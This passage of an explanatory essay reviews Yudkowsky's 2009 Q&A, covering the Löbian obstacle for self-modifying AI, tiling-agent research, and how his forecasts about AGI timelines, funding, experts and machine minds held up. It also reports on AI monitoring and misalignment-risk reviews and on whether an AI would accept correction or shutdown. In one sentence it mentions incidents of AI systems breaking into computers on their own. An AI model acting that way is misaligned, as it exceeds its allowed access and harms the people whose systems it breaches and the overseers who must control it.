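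The 37% figure also depends on each mistake being fatal and irreversible. An AI that kept its old version running and was able to restore it could tolerate a higher error rate, unless a mistake affected its wish to restore that version.

### The Löbian obstacle

The plan ran into a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any proof system at least as strong as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If such a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can already prove the statement itself.

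By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if this system proves 1 = 2, then 1 = 2" also proves that 1 = 2, and is therefore worthless, even though the quoted statement seems harmless. The example also gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. As the course notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* state it, no sufficiently strong theory can prove its own consistency.

For a self-modifying AI, the trouble arises in four steps:

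1. The AI accepts a rewrite only if it can prove that the new version will do nothing dangerous.
2. The new version has the same axioms and follows the same rule, so it acts only when it has proved that an action is safe.
3. The AI cannot list everything the new version will do, especially if the new version is cleverer. It has to argue in general that the new version acts only on proofs of safety, and that whatever these axioms prove safe really is safe.
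4. That argument requires the AI to prove that its own proofs are trustworthy. By Löb's theorem, it can do this for a particular action only if it can already prove that action safe directly. If it could do it for every action, it would be able to "prove" that every action was safe, including the disastrous ones.

An AI of this kind must therefore reject even a harmless, slightly faster copy of itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

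One way around it is for each version to trust a slightly weaker one. The LessWrong post *How to cheat Löb's Theorem* illustrates this with a series of programs. AI(7)'s axioms include the principle that whatever AI(6) can prove is true, so AI(7) can approve AI(6). AI(6) can approve AI(5) in the same way. But AI(7) cannot approve another AI(7), and after seven rewrites the series reaches AI(0), which trusts no successor. Starting at a billion would only delay this, and the AI would trust less mathematics after every rewrite, even though the rewrites are meant to make it smarter.

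The post proposed replacing the number with a symbol, K, that could stand for any whole number. The AI would accept a rewrite if it could prove that the new version was safe for K more steps. Since K could be as large as anyone liked, any finite series of rewrites would be safe. The first proofs contained mistakes, and the post's author wondered whether the idea was one of the "cheap tricks" that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already tried.

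Dai had suggested a different solution on a mailing list around 2004, in which the AI would only have to show that the new version's theorem prover proved exactly the same theorems as the old one. A commenter on *AI reflection problem*, a LessWrong post about a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2011, objected that this would let an AI copy its prover but not its rule for acting on the prover's results.

The problem Yudkowsky would not describe in Q18 was very probably the Löbian obstacle. He had been asking about it since that mailing-list discussion, and he posted *The Cartoon Guide to Löb’s Theorem* in August 2008, a year before his season with Herreshoff. In the Baez interview he called it part of "the class of problems I'm currently working on", and Herreshoff later co-wrote the paper about it with him. It also closely fits what he did report in Q18, a formal account of why the obvious method fails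 and one unsatisfactory hack. But none of these sources explicitly identifies it as the 2009 work.

If it was, the secrecy did not last, since Yudkowsky devoted much of his 2011 Singularity Summit talk to the problem. Even then, one commenter suspected that he and Herreshoff had solved it and were "keeping mum". Another doubted that Yudkowsky would think it ethical to advertise a problem as open after solving it.

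### What the 2013 paper solved

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff released a draft of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* in June 2013. They had improved it at two MIRI workshops, the first with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano. A "tiling" agent approves successors that resemble it and share its goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The paper showed that agents reasoning by logic could use technical devices to avoid the obstacle, including in a partly known world, provided the world followed fixed rules.

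Yudkowsky said that this left the harder problems open. A real AI has to act on probabilities, and a probable claim, unlike a valid proof, can be undermined by new facts. The paper had only a crude extension to such cases. It also had no good rule for an AI with limited computing power, which cannot search for the best possible successor and should not settle for any that is merely good enough.

He defended the unrealistic setting by comparing it to chess. Knowing how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power is far from enough to build a chess computer, but someone who cannot describe even that does not understand the game. In Q9 he had likewise recommended starting with a precise, impractical AI and then moving to a precise, practical one.

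Some follow-up work came quickly. Christiano came to the first workshop with an idea for a system that could reason consistently about its own probabilities. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky recalled that the group spent a week proving that version after version would fail and then, the day after the workshop was supposed to end, found one that seemed to work. In *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) showed that an agent relying on proofs could justify small changes to itself that left most of its design intact, given certain assumptions about the outside world.

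### Would a real AI reason this way?

One commenter on the 2013 draft was glad to see technical research, saying that a year earlier MIRI had seemed to be spending its money on "Harry Potter fanfiction and popular science books". Another doubted that the research was relevant. He argued that MIRI had picked one of perhaps ten billion equally likely ways to model a future AI, and could as well have modelled a self-improving AI on the Chinese economy. Yudkowsky replied that he would also find a formal model of a self-reproducing economy interesting. He thought that a precise model lets critics say exactly what it leaves out, and that a list of five important properties missing from his own would be real progress.

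Jacob Steinhardt made a more specific objection on LessWrong. People predict their own behaviour fairly well without proving theorems about it, and he saw no reason an AI should be different. Programmers also routinely prove useful facts about particular programs, even though no method works for all programs. An AI could choose changes that were easy to check, or require a proof of safety for each one.

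Benja Fallenstein, who worked on the problem with MIRI, answered that requiring a proof with each change was where MIRI had started. The designer of the first AI trusts that rule because he believes whatever the AI proves safe is safe. The first AI has to be able to reason the same way about the second, and so on to a millionth version whose design nobody today could follow. Fallenstein agreed that ordinary human reasoning avoids the obstacle, but did not think it was reliable enough. He expected that a copy of Steinhardt's brain, run on a computer and allowed to make billions of changes to itself, would either ruin its values or stop early for lack of confidence.

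Steinhardt agreed that this was roughly where they differed. He thought some form of reasoning closer to human reasoning might be safe enough. Christiano took a position between them. He said that MIRI had overstated the importance of his own result, but that nobody yet had a formal account of how an agent can think "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality".

In that answer, Fallenstein explains why an AI that relies on proofs would meet the obstacle, but gives less reason to expect anyone to build such an AI. The success of deep learning has since made it look unlikely that anyone will. Modern systems learn their behaviour from data, and their developers cannot describe most of that behaviour precisely enough to prove anything about it.

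### Trust without proof

Later researchers tried to study the same question without relying on proofs. In April 2013 Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, pointed out that Löb's theorem does not hold for reasoning with probabilities. Demski and colleagues built on this in 2025, asking when an agent that chooses whatever has the highest expected value would not want to change its later self.

Their simplest theorem concerns Dai's corrected theory, in which the agent chooses a whole policy at once. If an agent's rewards depend only on what it does, not on how it thinks, it never strictly prefers a policy that involves rewriting itself, because it can get the same result by acting as its rewritten self would. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that has settled everything in advance never has to trust a later self whose choices it cannot foresee.

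They therefore prove a second result, under much stronger assumptions, for Dai's first version, where the agent makes each choice as it comes. Each rewrite can change only one response to one situation and cannot trigger further rewrites. The agent must also know how good its future choice will be, or overestimate it, without knowing what the choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. Even then, the theorem shows only that the agent has no positive reason to rewrite itself, so it might still be indifferent.

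Demski and colleagues call their results sketches and say that such theorems have "a long way to go" before they can yield much practical advice. The researchers also hope eventually to cover trust between people and AI, including whether an AI would let people correct it or shut it down.

No leading developer has reported using TDT, its successors or tiling theorems to build or check an AI system. Developers train and test today's models, but they do not prove that the next model will be safe before they make it. MIRI had moved most of its effort to other research by 2017, and in 2020 it gave up on that research as its main hope. People still worry about AI systems that change themselves. In June 2026, a LessWrong post on the safety of continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its release, linked to the 2013 announcement.

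## How did his expectations about AI compare with events?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did their research for a kind of AI that nobody has built. In other answers, Yudkowsky said what he expected of other people's AI: when it might arrive, who would build it and how, whether money and experts would help, and how people might notice that a machine had feelings.

### When AI would arrive

In Q17 a reader asked for an up-to-date estimate, with confidence intervals, of when somebody might develop a general AI that was not Friendly. Yudkowsky declined because giving dates and probabilities felt to him like "pulling numbers out of thin air", and he thought they would misrepresent even the little he did know. Looking instead at his own behavior, he said he was not acting as if an unfriendly AI would kill him tomorrow, or as if the world could "safely take until 2050".

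Other people were willing to give numbers. In *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Vassar put the chance at slightly under 10% by 2030 and slightly over 85% by 2080, if civilisation carried on much as before. SIAI had been building a mathematical model of the question since summer 2008. A commenter under the videos told Yudkowsky to talk to Shane Legg, an AI researcher whose estimate peaked around 2028. In *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, the blogger Al Fin (2009) gave Legg's range as 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval from 2018 to 2036.

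Legg's prediction has hardly changed since. At the end of 2011 he said he was keeping it, with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the mean. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he now sees a 50 percent chance that by 2028 an agent will be able to do the mental tasks most people typically perform. He expects an AI capable of the full range of human thought, including developing new scientific theories, three to six years after that.

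The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published an update in November 2026. Everyone who wrote it thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. If they are right, Legg's old estimate was very good and Vassar's figure for 2030 was much too low. Yudkowsky's answer fits their forecast, but it would also have fitted AI arriving in 2015 or 2045, so it earns him little credit. After the target dates he had set for SIAI around 2001, he had good reason to be careful. He was still careful in a 2023 talk, where he said that nobody knew how to calculate the date. His "wild guess" was that it would take zero to two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

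### Who would build it

Yudkowsky was more definite about who would build AI. He started to rank academic research first, then corrected himself and chose commercial projects. He meant start-ups, hedge funds and companies improving their own internal AI, and he said Google could count. Academia came second because researchers there could try speculative ideas. The military came third because it could hire clever people and give them plenty of computing power. He thought a general AI was unlikely to come from car factories and the like, or to evolve by accident, because people working on the problem would build one first.

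Yudkowsky soon helped one of the commercial projects. Legg first came across the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, when Yudkowsky still wanted to build AI as fast as possible. In 2010 Legg founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Yudkowsky introduced the founders to Peter Thiel, who became an early investor, and Google bought the company in 2014. The following year Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if someone was going to build AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They then founded OpenAI with several others, and some of its staff left in 2021 to start Anthropic.

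Steven Byrnes doubts that SIAI's own plan to build an AI did much to start this race. He guesses that Hassabis expected SIAI to fail and thought of it as a safety group. The introduction to Thiel is harder to dismiss as a cause, although an ambitious company might well have found other investors.

Yudkowsky's ranking was right. Universities supplied important ideas, including the 2012 image-recognition network from Toronto that made deep learning famous, but companies built the most powerful systems, largely because they could pay for enormous amounts of computing power. Yudkowsky had mentioned that advantage only for the military.

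### Theory before programs

In Q12 a reader asked whether approximate approaches to AI had a future. Yudkowsky saw no reason for SIAI to fund any. He said plenty of people were already writing such programs because they were easier than theory and brought papers and prestige, but the programs rarely led to a sudden insight into how intelligence works. He wanted very specific mathematics, like Judea Pearl's work on Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how events influence one another, with probabilities attached.

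He was harsher about work labeled AGI. In Q26 he said that every example he could think of failed immediately. He attributed this partly to selection, because a sensible academic who had solved a piece of the problem would call it plain AI to protect his reputation. The AGI label therefore went mostly to people who wrongly thought they had solved the whole problem.

Deep learning succeeded without the theory he wanted. Programmers write a fairly short program that sets up a network with a vast number of adjustable values, and training changes those values until the outputs fit the data. A large language model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of a text. Even advocates of neural networks did not foresee how well this would work. The journalist Robert Wright (2026), who interviewed Geoffrey Hinton in 1983, thinks the power of today's language models was only vaguely implicit in Hinton's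 approach, and that Hinton grasped it much later.

In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that deep learning had advanced faster and earlier than his position in the 2008 debate with Hanson had implied. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that OpenAI's model GPT-4 had already gone further than he had expected the approach to reach, and he agreed when Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong.

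Readers still disagree about what the mistake was. In blog posts from 2008, Yudkowsky mocked people who were excited about neural networks. Some take this as a prediction that the networks would fail. Others think he only meant that their resemblance to the brain was no reason to expect success, and that success by a method nobody understood would be bad news for safety. One critic complains that the remarks are so vague that his defenders can call him right whatever happens.

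The videos do not settle how accurate Yudkowsky's expectations were. In Q17 he accepted that someone might get a powerful AI without understanding it, and imagined self-modifying programs that wander about and "amble into a pot of gold". In Q12 he said that exploring at random would become a bad idea once computers and AI were stronger. But he expected little from methods that don't require understanding, and they have since produced systems that write software and prove difficult theorems.

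Yudkowsky also claimed that an AI built without a precise theory would not be safe, saying in Q9 that its builders were "completely doomed". In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It also found the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

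In December, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the company's models, stopped treating a full explanation of neural networks as its main aim. It had more success translating their internal activity into text, and the company already uses monitors based on such tools. The team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. This supports Yudkowsky's worry that people would build AI they did not understand. It does not support "completely doomed", because today's models have not caused a catastrophe and nobody knows whether better monitoring will be enough for stronger ones.

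In a 2026 LessWrong discussion, commenters disagreed about whether more theory would have helped. One said that the steam engine came more than a century before thermodynamics and gave scientists something to measure. Another replied that James Watt's improved engine had depended on Joseph Black's earlier research into heat. The deeper disagreement was about whether intelligence has a compact theory at all. Richard Ngo argued that physics and life had also looked hopelessly complicated before Newton and Darwin. A sceptic thought that any such theory would need absurdly simplified assumptions. Ngo's examples show that a messy subject can turn out to have a simple theory, but they can't be used to predict how long it will take to find one.

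### Whether money would help

In Q5 Yudkowsky called civilisation's spending on Friendly AI "ludicrously low". But he thought that if the cause became a fad and attracted billions of dollars, the money would probably produce "anti-science instead of science". He said that few people can work well on a problem when they don't find out at once whether they were wrong, and that prestigious newcomers would publish a lot of noise and drown out the people doing sound work. He made an exception for SIAI. This favoured his own institute, although a small group can use an extra million dollars more carefully than a whole field can use billions.

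The field has since received far more money than SIAI ever had. Open Philanthropy, which became the field's dominant charitable funder, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and in early 2025 planned to give about $40 million over five months for technical safety research. Companies and governments also fund safety work, but companies rarely publish their safety budgets, so it is hard to say whether the total has reached the billions Yudkowsky had in mind.

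Ngo thinks the alignment community got bad results, because it wanted to advance safety faster than AI's general abilities and mostly did the opposite. Others in the 2026 discussion blamed the influence of a single large funder whose agenda conflicted with that of the field's founders. One participant disagreed, saying that interpretability and technical safety research had become surprisingly good in two or three years. Ngo found this bizarre after a run of incidents in which AI systems broke into computers on their own. Another commenter suggested that abilities were easier to improve than safety, in which case the outcome might not have been anyone's mistake.

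Ngo's complaint differs from Yudkowsky's forecast. Yudkowsky expected useless research, but some safety research turned out to be very useful commercially. For example, safety was part of the reason researchers developed ways to train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and this training also made chatbots much better products.

### Why the experts disagreed

In the question thread, Yudkowsky told Hanson that almost no academics had considered his arguments. Hanson then asked how many words of Yudkowsky's writing a world-class AI expert would have to read before Yudkowsky felt any need to explain why the expert disagreed. Yudkowsky gave no number, but said he would take notice of anyone who broke the problem into parts and argued about each one, as the philosopher David Chalmers had done at the Singularity Summit.

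Hanson thought this looked like a contest over status. Yudkowsky had not put his main arguments into a short paper for a standard journal, and he had not asked the members of the AI panel for their reasons. Yudkowsky answered that they would ignore him whatever he did. If Eric Horvitz, a panel member he respected, asked him questions, Yudkowsky would send him a chapter he had written and take the time to organise his own blog posts. Vassar had another explanation, at least for people who shared most of Hanson's outlook. He thought libertarians disliked the idea of a single AI in control too much to accept the argument for it.

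Another reader pointed out that most biologists reject cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, although Hanson believes in it. The reader said that most of these biologists had probably never given cryonics much thought, and that the same could be true of AI researchers and the Singularity. Hanson agreed that it was a good comparison, but said that contrarians are only sometimes right and the question was how an outsider could tell when.

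Many experts have since come to share part of Yudkowsky's concern. In May 2023 Hinton, Hassabis, Altman and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hinton now warns, in Wright's words, of "the very real prospect of catastrophe, even extinction". Later in 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median answer was around 5%, far below Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

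Yudkowsky was right that the experts of 2009 had not thought enough about the danger. However, the success of language models probably persuaded more of them than his arguments did, and his old explanation, a lack of thought, no longer applies to those who disagree. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, has argued with him in public and still rejects his conclusions.

### How to notice a mind

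In Q24 a reader asked how Yudkowsky decided which physical systems had experiences that mattered morally. He did not know, and gave three warning signs instead:

- The AI learns through something like pleasure and pain and can also reflect on its own thoughts.
- It cares how people treat it for its own sake, and not as a means to another goal.
- It starts talking, unprompted, about its own existence or the mystery of experience.

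He thought developers who avoided all three would "hopefully" not create a person by accident. He saw learning from pleasure and pain as a leftover of evolution that designers could easily do without. He also worried that an AI might create people inside itself, because the most accurate model of a person would probably be a person. In Q29 he said that if this was unavoidable, he would have to look for a Friendly AI design that modelled people less.

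Developers have not avoided the signs. They routinely train language models by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network according to a score for each answer, though nobody knows whether anything in this process resembles pleasure or pain. There is also some evidence of self-reflection. In October 2025 Anthropic reported an experiment in which researchers inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything. The best-performing model detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

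Anthropic included a welfare assessment in the system card for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In tests, the model avoided harmful tasks and tended to end abusive conversations when it could. When two copies talked to each other without a set task, they nearly always turned to consciousness and their own existence, often in a spiritual tone. Anthropic said it was deeply uncertain whether the model had any welfare. In August 2025, the company let two of its models end persistently abusive conversations in its chat application.

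By Yudkowsky's test, such talk should mean "probable trouble", but he was imagining an AI that arrived at the subject on its own. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing about inner life, and companies then train them in how to talk about themselves. Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that interviewed Claude Opus 4 before its release, found that the model's statements about its own experience depended heavily on how the interviewer framed the question. Such talk would be stronger evidence in a model that had never read about consciousness. His sign about treatment has a similar weakness, because a model can copy a person's objection to abuse without caring about it.

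### How good is his forecasting record?

Garfinkel wrote *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* after Yudkowsky began saying in 2022 that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel argued that people should not give this estimate more weight than one from any other intelligent person who had studied the subject for a long time. He cited Yudkowsky's early target dates for AI and his 1999 expectation that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", with human extinction as the likely result.

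In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky had expected a few deep insights to let a small team's AI transform the world quickly, even on modest computers. Hanson had put more weight on computing power and on how much a system had learned. Garfinkel thought the progress of the 2010s fitted Hanson's view better. Some readers objected that modern AI uses simple, general designs that fit into a few dozen lines of code, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view. Hanson had also praised Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand, which now looks like a dead end. Yudkowsky claims that he came out of the debate better than Hanson. Both sides have a point about the design of modern AI, but no small team has transformed the world with an AI running on modest computers.

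Ngo replied that anyone who breaks new ground will make some bad predictions, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought people should correct for that and still take his general outlook very seriously, because Yudkowsky had identified the problem when almost nobody else had.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, answered that the exact numbers matter when people choose what to work on. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic makes a lasting difference in only one case in ten thousand, compared with half of cases if the figure is 50%. Ngo replied that people should adopt a less confident version of Yudkowsky's whole view, including his opinion of which projects could still achieve anything, rather than use his raw figures this way.

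In a later comment, Garfinkel conceded that he had not properly defended his claim about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky, but he stood by his criticism that Yudkowsky tends to make dramatic and overconfident predictions. The videos only partly support this criticism. Yudkowsky refused to predict a date for AI in Q17, but in Q9, filmed in the same session, he was sure that builders without a precise theory were doomed.
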